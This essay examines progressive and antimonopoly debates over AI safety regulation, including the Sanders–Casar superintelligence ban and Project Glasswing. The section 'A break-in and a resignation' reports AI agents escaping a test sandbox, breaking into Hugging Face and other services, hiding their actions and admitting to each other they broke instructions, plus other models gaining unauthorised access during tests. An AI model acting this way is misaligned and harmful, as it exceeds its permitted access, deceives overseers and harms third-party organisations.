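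Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, saying that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about one AI risk may lead people to look at others. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort. The paper argues more convincingly that the critics haven't proved their case than that they are wrong.

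### What governments wrote down

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for influence in another way, by comparing government policies with the assumptions in three texts: one from an organisation that warns of extinction, Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster development, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute. They found the first text's assumptions in Biden's order, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to identify dangerous models, and in the work of Britain's AI Security Institute on extreme risks.

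But Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that scholarship on present harms informed the EU's AI Act, and that the British institute studies bias and misuse as well. They argue that the threshold in Biden's order sidelines labour and economic harms, while Swoboda and colleagues cite the same order as proof that politicians had not forgotten such harms. The order contained both the threshold and provisions on those harms, so the threshold alone is weak evidence of the order's overall balance. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, so they show that the ideas resemble policy but not that they influenced it.

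Counts of documents give a broader picture. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. They used classifications that recorded whether each document mentioned any of 24 risks and whether it set out detailed measures against them. A selection of the results:

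| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
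| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

The collection gives progressive critics some support. Weapons and mass harm come up more often than discrimination, and only one document deals in detail with concentrated power, which is AI Now's central concern. But an AI escaping human control, the danger most often associated with extinction, comes up no more often than environmental harm. If anything drew Washington's attention away from present harms, it was more likely concern about security and competition than fear of losing control of AI.

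These figures combine six years, so they cannot show whether attention to one risk fell as attention to another rose. A short clause counts as much as a major executive order, and the collection leaves out general laws, which may already cover some of the neglected harms. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. MIT, whose researchers ran the mapping project, warns that the model tended to find coverage where there was little.

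A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, reports a different ranking, with alignment and control at the top and labour displacement lower down. Even the top category scored barely high enough to count as a bare mention. The post's explanation for the ranking is that AI companies already work on alignment, whereas dealing with displaced workers would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to coordinate. If so, legislators would neglect labour even without talk of extinction.

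### Bills in the states

American states have passed far more AI legislation than Congress, and little of it concerns catastrophic risk. *The State of State AI* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum, classifies 2.9 percent of the state bills it covers under frontier and foundation models and another 5.4 percent under "AI safety." Employment alone accounts for 9.6 percent, and high-risk systems and automated decisions for 11.7 percent.

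The total also grew quickly, from fewer than 200 bills in 2023 to more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Legislators plainly still took up other subjects in those years, after the warnings had become famous, though bills about catastrophe could have displaced some others even as a small share of a growing total.

In 2026 state lawmakers shifted further towards harms that are already visible. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, and reports that at least a dozen of these bills became law, more than in any other category of AI legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, links the interest in chatbots to reports of teenage suicides. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes separate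 bills on health care, employment and pricing algorithms alongside those on frontier models. By 1 July, more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws in the current term, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

A bill count is a crude measure, since the fight over a single bill like SB 1047 may draw more lobbying and press coverage than a dozen uncontroversial deepfake bills. But the general claim that warnings of catastrophe keep legislators from acting on present harms does not fit these figures, and some progressive legislators now work on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

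### Research and money

Researchers also neglect some present harms. In a keyword search of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, *Brainrot* found that misinformation and discrimination were the most common safety topics, ahead of malicious uses such as weapons and cyberattacks. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with cognitive and mental health. The paper suggests that company incentives and the difficulty of measuring such harms are among the reasons. The search did not count papers on loss of control, so it does not show how much research effort went to that risk.

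The claim is hardest to judge for grants. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that existential risk draws money and talent away from work on social harms, and note that some people on the other side dispute that there is an imbalance. Established groups kept their funding at first. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and a few awards don't show what donors would have given otherwise or how many groups never got started.

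The claim is strongest for particular meetings and institutions with limited room on their agendas. At the 2023 British summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as a climate summit gives warming priority over habitat loss. That may justify the organisers' choice, but they still gave most of the roundtables on risk to catastrophe.

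## Why do some progressives now call for a ban on superintelligence?

In 2023 progressive critics mostly wanted politicians to spend less time on warnings of catastrophe. By 2026 some of the best-known progressives in Congress were repeating those warnings and citing them as a reason to stop the companies that had made them. They began with data centres. On 25 March, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which he had announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York.

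### Executives as witnesses

The bill's findings consist largely of statements by technology executives. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicts that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Larry Ellison of Oracle expects constant surveillance to keep citizens on their best behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works in the industry, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Sanders also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. In its press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office cited the 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause.

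Sanders treats statements like these as admissions, while the AI Now Institute regards them as a kind of advertising. In September, Common Dreams reported, he said that company leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology" and that it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. If a company says it may lose control of its product, a government has some reason to step in, whatever the company's motive. But a claim made to impress investors is poor evidence of danger, so Hinton's statements support Sanders's case better than Suleyman's do.

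The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or server racks that use very large amounts of power. Congress could lift the freeze only by passing laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, and include policies to prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could veto them. The bill would also ban the export of AI chips and computers to any country without comparable laws.

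### Doubts among safety advocates

People who had worried about catastrophic risk for years had reservations about the bill. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that it was not well thought out. It never defined "safe" or "effective", the standards that AI products would have to meet. He also feared that AI development would move to countries with even weaker rules. He called the bill's export controls "at best a stopgap", and the bill didn't address how to reach an international treaty. The same issue of his newsletter reported that Chinese chipmakers already held 41 percent of China's AI chip market, so American export controls would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

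A moratorium on construction also leaves existing data centres running. Developers could keep training models in them, and better methods would get more out of the same chips. The freeze would probably slow the industry, but developers could still produce a dangerous model.

Hashim's larger worry was about the coalition behind the bill. Sanders talked about human extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, much as Kamala Harris had done in London in 2023. Anton Leicht, whom Hashim quotes, points out that environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies and constituencies than advocates focused on catastrophic risk, so safety advocates will tend to lose when the coalition has to choose. A compromise on electricity bills and union jobs could easily satisfy most supporters of a moratorium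 while doing nothing about superintelligence.

Later votes support Leicht. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

The distrust is mutual. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. Hashim still suspected that an alliance with the populists might be the only way to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda. He thought it optimistic, if not naive, to expect strong rules from the usual technocratic process.

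### What the ban would prohibit

Sanders's next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, dealt with the models themselves. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, applied the term to any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the day they introduced the bill, an AI had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, which appeared in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Current models already match people at many tasks, so the first wording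 might have outlawed products on sale. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, a capability that seems hard for a regulator to test.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the bill would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system. A separate pause would apply to advanced models that fall short of superintelligence. Landes puts the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and its approval before deploying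 one.

The department would monitor models from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, which partly fills the gap Hashim saw in the moratorium bill.

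This is licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues warned could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. Sanders wants the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop the rules, but many of them work or have worked for frontier developers, so the companies could still influence the department through its need for expertise. A ban on superintelligence looks like one of the bright-line rules that the AI Now Institute prefers, but to enforce it the department would need the companies' knowledge to judge what a model can do.

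The bill's prospects are poor. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder measures. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders asked the new majority to pass the ban, the pause and the data-centre moratorium. But unfinished bills must be reintroduced when a new Congress begins, and President Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight.

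### A break-in and a resignation

The sponsors had new evidence to cite by September. In July, OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services, MeriTalk reported.

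Sanders's office also cited incidents at two other companies. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up.

These incidents support the sponsors' case better than quotations from executives do. They had victims, and they are hard to explain as publicity, because few customers want a product that breaks into other companies. The OpenAI agents were also still being tested, so a law covering only products on the market would not have applied to them. That is a fair argument for regulating development as well as release. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a break-in during a hacking test, though alarming, falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

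In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Common Dreams reported that he feared the company's technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said many in the industry shared his concern. Someone who gives up a job at a leading AI company to issue a warning has no obvious commercial motive, which counts against the claim that such warnings are commercially motivated, at least when they come from individuals.

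Several current employees at AI companies have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would shut down much of their employers' work. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong. Another, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. People who want to entrench their employer's power don't usually campaign for a law that could dissolve it, though this doesn't show that the employees' forecasts are right.

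### Why a voluntary slowdown did not satisfy them

On 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down and let outside evaluators check their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Sanders replied that this was "not enough", and that when you are racing towards a cliff you hit the brakes. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

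Sanders also makes the authorship claim, although he thinks the danger is real. He mainly objected to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules. His office noted that the big AI companies had earlier indicated they would halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and complained that they were racing ahead anyway.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, said that Amodei "doesn't go nearly far enough". He asked Amodei to say publicly whether he agreed with Coxon that AI could wipe out humanity. He also compared AI executives to a priesthood that speaks Latin to keep everyone else in the dark, which is close to the AI Now Institute's complaint about corporate expertise. In a video, he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, though in the accompanying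 post he called for a pause. He also wanted civil and criminal liability for developers whose AI breaks the law.

The journalist David Sirota agreed with Khanna and thought executives would "instantly make AI far safer" if they were personally liable for mass destruction. Liability suits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where a victim can sue and a company can pay. It works less well for the catastrophe Coxon fears, because no court would be left to award damages. Someone who takes extinction seriously therefore has a reason to want Casar's ban as well as Khanna's penalties.

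Others doubted that the executives meant what they said. Juliette Kayyem, who teaches homeland security at Harvard, said Amodei should cancel Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public: "Then I'll believe he's serious." Few people who question the executives' motives name something that would change their minds, as she did.

By 1 December Amodei had gone further and proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that safety experts thought his proposal would still allow dangerous progress. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar said. In September the critics could object that a voluntary slowdown left the companies in charge. That objection is weaker against a law, but Casar's complaint still applies because a law that slows development allows companies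 to reach superintelligence eventually.

### Does a ban concede too much?

Émile Torres, who wrote the essay on the "TESCREAL bundle" with Timnit Gebru, accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects the ideology of the people building it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of professing respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. This appeal to consent has an advantage over Sanders's use of executives' forecasts, because a person can object to being put at risk without knowing how large the risk is.

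A group of activists writing in The Progressive reached a similar position from the politics of war, climate and immigration. They worry equally about AI that escapes control and AI that obeys a dictator perfectly. They want the public to heed the industry's warnings but reject its claim that only the industry can prevent the danger. They argue that data centres give the public leverage because the largest models need land, permits and electricity. They also want licences and independent evaluations for powerful systems. To those who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, they reply that Silicon Valley is planning to build it as a business. That reply is too hasty, since business plans often fail, but even a failed attempt uses money, power and water.

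Other progressives still think superintelligence is a fantasy. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in a post that Common Dreams quoted in November. She located the danger in the "technofascists" who control the software. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings and promises both exaggerate what AI can do. Prescod-Weinstein was not discussing the Sanders bills, but both views imply an objection to them. Sanders has asked Congress to adopt executives' predictions as its official findings, and if these critics are right, those predictions are sales talk.

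Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, suggests that some on the left deny that AI is powerful because a world-changing product would contradict their view of the technology industry as vapid and the people in it as thieves. This may explain why the denial appeals to them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The disagreement matters more for the ban than for the moratorium. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a myth could still vote for a moratorium for the AI Now Institute's reasons, to protect the environment and people from higher electricity bills. That legislator might also support the new department and its safety reviews, but would have little reason to vote for prison terms for building superintelligence.

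## How do antimonopoly scholars judge AI safety regulation?

The Sanders and Casar ban makes sense only if superintelligence is possible. Antimonopoly scholars can leave that question open because they object mainly to how few companies control AI. They don't oppose safety rules as such, but they distrust rules that the largest companies help to write. They also think safety rules will work badly unless governments deal with market power too.

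American courts mostly judge competition cases by whether consumers were harmed. Antimonopoly scholars think this test misses much of the harm monopolies do, since a company can give its product away and still have power over its suppliers, its smaller rivals and the legislature. So besides antitrust, they draw on older law, especially the rules that governments once wrote for railways, telephone networks and electricity companies.

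The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) apply the antimonopoly tradition to AI in detail in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They circulated a draft in October 2023, and the Yale Law & Policy Review later published the article. They start with the supply chain, which they think lawyers had neglected.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application passes the request to one of OpenAI's models. In Narechania and Sitaraman's example, the model runs in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. The machines needed to make the smallest chips cost up to $200 million each, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. The supply chain has four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The model layer also includes the training data and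 the means of accessing a model, which may be a public download or a connection that the developer controls.

The recent market shares for chips and cloud computing come from the *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank in Washington and Brussels that campaigns against monopoly. The shares for models and applications come from *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), by a law professor who rejects the antimonopoly school's conclusions.

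| Layer | Suppliers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia has 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models | 2024 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the world market | 2024 |
| Models | At least 14 developers in the American market, 6 of them large technology companies | August 2025 |
| Applications (chatbots only) | ChatGPT has 75 percent of the American market, Microsoft Copilot 9.4 percent, Perplexity 7.4 percent and Google Gemini almost 6 percent | December 2025 |

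Narechania and Sitaraman expect the concentration in chips and cloud computing to last. Data centres cost so much that few companies can build them. Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider, partly because some providers charge them to take their data out. Some businesses have said that even a 20 percent discount elsewhere would not persuade them to move. In the model layer, a product that keeps learning from its users improves as more people use it, which attracts more users.

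Counting model developers makes them look more independent than they are. According to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

### What a dominant supplier can do

A company that controls one layer can favour itself in the next. A cloud provider that also sells models can charge its own model team less than it charges a competitor, or copy a customer's product, as several firms have accused Amazon of doing. Venture investors describe a "kill zone" around dominant companies where they prefer not to fund start-ups. Narechania and Sitaraman also report that Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines' access to the search technology it licensed to them when they tried to use it to train AI models.

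The antimonopoly scholars take some of their evidence from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm whose co-founder made the libertarian case against AI rules. The firm supplied their diagram of the supply chain and estimated that the top fifty public software companies could gain about $100 billion in market value by running their own computing instead of renting it.

Some of the harms they describe are safety problems. If hospitals relied on a single diagnostic model during a pandemic, one flaw could produce the same wrong diagnosis everywhere, and doctors would have no alternative. An army that depended on one model would run a similar risk. These dangers come from concentration, so people can take them seriously without believing in superintelligence.

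The last set of harms is political. A handful of models could shape what people read, and rich companies can use their money to influence legislators, including on AI regulation.

### Why they want rules in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust cases would come too late to deal with monopoly. Enforcers usually have to wait for harm and then sue one company at a time, and they may lose because the Supreme Court has narrowed the law. In one case, AT&T charged rival internet providers a high wholesale price for network access while selling its own retail service at a low price. The rivals could not compete, but the Court rejected their claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale.

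Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too fast for early rules. They argue that its supply chain changes more slowly than its products. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little to regulate a young technology, but by the time they know enough, its makers are too powerful to regulate.

Antimonopoly scholars distrust company-led safety rules for much the same reason. Narechania and Sitaraman quote Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who observed that when governments hold back, the industry sets norms in its own interest. A voluntary safety standard is one such norm, and so is a law that copies it, if the companies' practices determine what counts as safe.

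Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act at the stage when officials know least about a technology and so depend most on the companies for information. This dependence is a much bigger problem for safety rules than for rules about market structure, since an official needs hardly any expert help to find out whether a cloud company owns a model developer.

### The remedies

The simplest remedy is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. In 1906 the Hepburn Act stopped American railways from carrying commodities produced by companies they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own coal, say, over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Google could then sell computing power or develop Gemini, but not both. They would not yet separate chips from cloud computing, because designing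 the two together may have engineering benefits.

Non-discrimination rules are milder than separation, because they let a company work in several layers as long as it treats outside customers as it treats itself. A cloud provider would publish its prices, serve any customer and charge a rival model developer what it charged its own. These rules are harder to enforce than separation, because a regulator has to watch what the company does, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they can't do without.

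Utility-style regulation can go further and set prices. Regulators of older networks often capped what a company could charge while allowing it a reasonable return on its investment. They also required networks to work together. Telephone companies, for example, had to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider, which made switching much easier. A common interface for AI models would let a programmer switch an application from OpenAI's model to Google's without rebuilding it. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model together while each keeps its own data, so that no single company gets all the benefit of learning from users.

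Publicly provided computing gives customers an alternative to private providers. Japan was building a supercomputer to offer cloud services to AI companies, and the United States has planned a National AI Research Resource to give researchers computing power and data. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that the American program could end up buying capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and so strengthen the companies it was supposed to compete with. They would also support a research cloud owned cooperatively by universities, nonprofits and government.

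Like the AI Now Institute's bright-line rules, these remedies don't require anyone to decide how dangerous a model is. But that also means they would do little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous one.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest ways to use the AI supply chain to reduce misuse. Since everyone who uses AI at scale depends on a few suppliers, lawmakers could make cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen customers. Lawmakers could also require customers to hold licences. Screening is in tension with non-discrimination, because a provider that can refuse customers it considers dangerous can also refuse customers who compete with it. Providers would have less room to abuse this power if a public body set the grounds for refusal.

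### From monopoly to a "safety cartel"

The Open Markets Institute has made a similar case to governments since 2023. That October, Max von Thun (2023), who directs the institute's European work, described Amazon's new deal with Anthropic in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*. Amazon would invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic would build its models on Amazon's cloud and chips and give Amazon's engineers privileged access to those models. Von Thun saw an unusual degree of coordination between the two companies.

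Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) followed in November. It called for governments to:

- ban discrimination by powerful platforms in essential services;
- take cloud computing out of the largest platforms' control and regulate it as a public utility;
- treat data that platforms collect through essential services as public;
- enforce copyright aggressively;
- undo the mergers and partnerships through which the platforms were gaining control of AI, and block new ones.

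The report wanted regulators to give priority to threats to liberty and democratic institutions, and to use existing laws before writing new ones.

In March 2025 the Open Markets Institute proposed most of this programme to the Trump administration, which was preparing a plan for AI. It objected that the administration equated protecting the largest technology companies with innovation. It also pointed out that Amazon had suspended Parler, a right-wing social network, from its cloud after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, an argument that might have appealed to conservatives. It mentioned safety only briefly, saying that concentration leaves customers with fewer products to choose from, including fewer safe models.

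By 2026 safety was at the centre of the debate. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, von Thun said many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held". But he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and were spending huge sums while cheaper rivals caught up. He concluded that governments should not let the companies "form a safety cartel".

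Von Thun's argument does not depend on the claim about motives. An executive who sincerely fears AI may still favour the precautions that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London whom Tom's Hardware also interviewed, likewise said the companies had both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". She found it suspicious that they called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. But those calls also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so sincere safety concerns explain the timing about as well as commercial motives do.

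As an alternative, von Thun points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test how they withstand attacks, secure them against hackers and report serious incidents. He also wants rules that let customers switch between companies' systems. The Act's advantage is that public institutions adopted it, but companies can influence public rules too. Birhane and colleagues say companies did so with the code of practice for general-purpose models.

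### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the critics a concrete case in spring 2026. Its model Claude Mythos reportedly found thousands of security flaws in a day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that criminals would use the model to attack critical infrastructure, so it did not release it publicly. Instead, it gave exclusive access to a preview version to Project Glasswing, a consortium it set up of more than 40 companies, which could use the model only to find and fix flaws. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

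Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that the consortium might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. She was concerned that 40 powerful firms sharing technical information in private could begin to align their conduct in other ways. She was also concerned that the consortium excludes some of its members' competitors. Google can secure its browser before competing browser makers get the same chance, and CrowdStrike, a large security firm, has a tool that smaller security firms lack. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also not members, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure.

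Singh's argument about exclusion needs more evidence than she gives. American law is much harder on a group that agrees to shut out competitors than on a single company that chooses its customers, as the AT&T case shows. She refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders, but she describes Anthropic as the founder and does not show that the members had any say in who else could join.

She also notes that AI firms have "cried wolf" before, since OpenAI called an early model, GPT-2, potentially too dangerous to release, and little harm followed its release. That comparison looks weaker now, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since broken into real organisations' systems during tests. But her legal argument doesn't depend on the comparison. AI Central explains that courts usually ask whether cooperation between competitors stays close to its stated purpose and how it affects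 competition, so a court can find a safety project unlawful without finding it insincere.

Singh doesn't want to end the project, but she suggests that its members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department could limit what members share, check that they use the model only for security, and consider how long their exclusive access should last. It used the same process during the COVID-19 pandemic to quickly clear cooperation between medical suppliers. A separate dispute arose in 2026 over whether AI companies should get broader permission to cooperate, through an antitrust waiver for slowing AI down.

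Glasswing isn't regulatory capture in the usual sense, since no regulator was involved. Singh's complaint is partly that there should have been one.

### Are AI markets concentrated at all?

Barnett thinks regulators are punishing crimes nobody has committed yet. He mainly attacks the theory of monopoly leverage, which holds that a company can use its dominance in one market to gain dominance in another. Economists at the University of Chicago and elsewhere famously objected to it. Suppose one company makes all shoe machinery, and shoemakers will pay at most $100 to use a machine and buy a batch of leather. If leather costs $20 elsewhere, the company can charge $80 for the machine. If it forces customers to buy its own leather at $30, they will pay only $70 for the machine, so it gains nothing.

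Barnett accepts an important exception for cases where a company ties two products together to keep out a competitor that is at least as efficient. The American government said Microsoft did this when it built a browser into Windows and restricted how Netscape could distribute its own. So the dispute over AI is largely about whether anyone is blocking access in this way.

Barnett defends partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, and his main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft committed about $13 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies reduced this exclusivity to a right of first refusal, and in October they dropped that too. OpenAI has bought computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and has licensed its chatbot to Apple. Barnett argues that without such a partnership, OpenAI might never have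 been able to enter the market, and that if regulators block these deals, only the largest companies will be able to afford to develop models.

This is good evidence that Microsoft did not lock OpenAI in. But regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union had all taken an interest in the partnership before its terms loosened, so their scrutiny may have contributed to the change. OpenAI's need for more computing power explains it at least as well.

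Barnett also counts 648 investments in AI firms by 13 large technology companies between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly in applications and software tools. The count does not reflect the size of the deals. Microsoft's investments in healthcare and legal applications were typically part of funding rounds of $100 million to $300 million, while its 2023 round with OpenAI was worth $10 billion.

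ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, goes further in *Antitrust and AI*, which is based on testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025. It calls competition healthy in chips, cloud computing and models, citing newcomers such as Anthropic and CoreWeave. It also takes the enormous sums that Amazon, Google and Meta planned to spend on AI as proof of a thriving industry, though an antimonopoly scholar could read the same sums as a sign of how much it costs to enter the market. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, adds that market shares at a single moment are poor guides in fast-changing industries.

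The two sides agree on more of the facts than they seem to. Barnett, like Narechania and Sitaraman, finds few suppliers of chips and cloud computing and many suppliers of applications. The critics have the stronger argument about models. Narechania and Sitaraman expected that many fields would end up with only one or a few foundation models, but Barnett could list 14 developers by August 2025, and von Thun now says that the leading ones are vulnerable. ChatGPT's 75 percent share is very large, but OpenAI built it from nothing in three years while competing with Google.

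Barnett still disagrees with Narechania and Sitaraman about what competition law is for. He wants proof of harm to consumers and notes that digital platforms have made many products cheap or free. For Narechania and Sitaraman, low prices would not settle whether three companies should control the computing everyone else depends on.

### More competitors, more danger?

People who worry about catastrophic risk can object for the opposite reason. They may agree that few companies can build the most capable models, and prefer it that way. Safety tests take time, and a company with ten rivals close behind has more to lose by waiting than a company with two. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will make a terrible mistake. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3 percent with three developers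 and nearly 10 percent with ten. Three companies can also agree to slow down more easily than thirty, and a regulator can watch them more closely.

Narechania and Sitaraman hope that competition will produce AI that is less biased and better at protecting privacy, because customers may prefer it. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, since most of the victims would never have bought the product.

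However, an industry with only a few leading companies isn't necessarily careful. Today's few leaders are racing each other. Loke says they are still trying riskier training methods that could make AI harder to control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the largest of these companies.

The effect on safety would also depend on the remedy. More competition in applications adds companies that sell AI without adding companies that train frontier models. Cheap public computing could add some companies that train them. A ban on partnerships with cloud companies might leave fewer independent developers, if Barnett is right that they need the money. Someone worried about a race might welcome having fewer developers.

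Antimonopoly rules could also be combined with a safety standard for every frontier developer, which would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by skipping tests. The AI Act duties that von Thun favours come close to such a standard, though they do not bind a company that keeps its models out of Europe.

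## Why do progressives disagree about whether open-weight AI weakens the largest companies?

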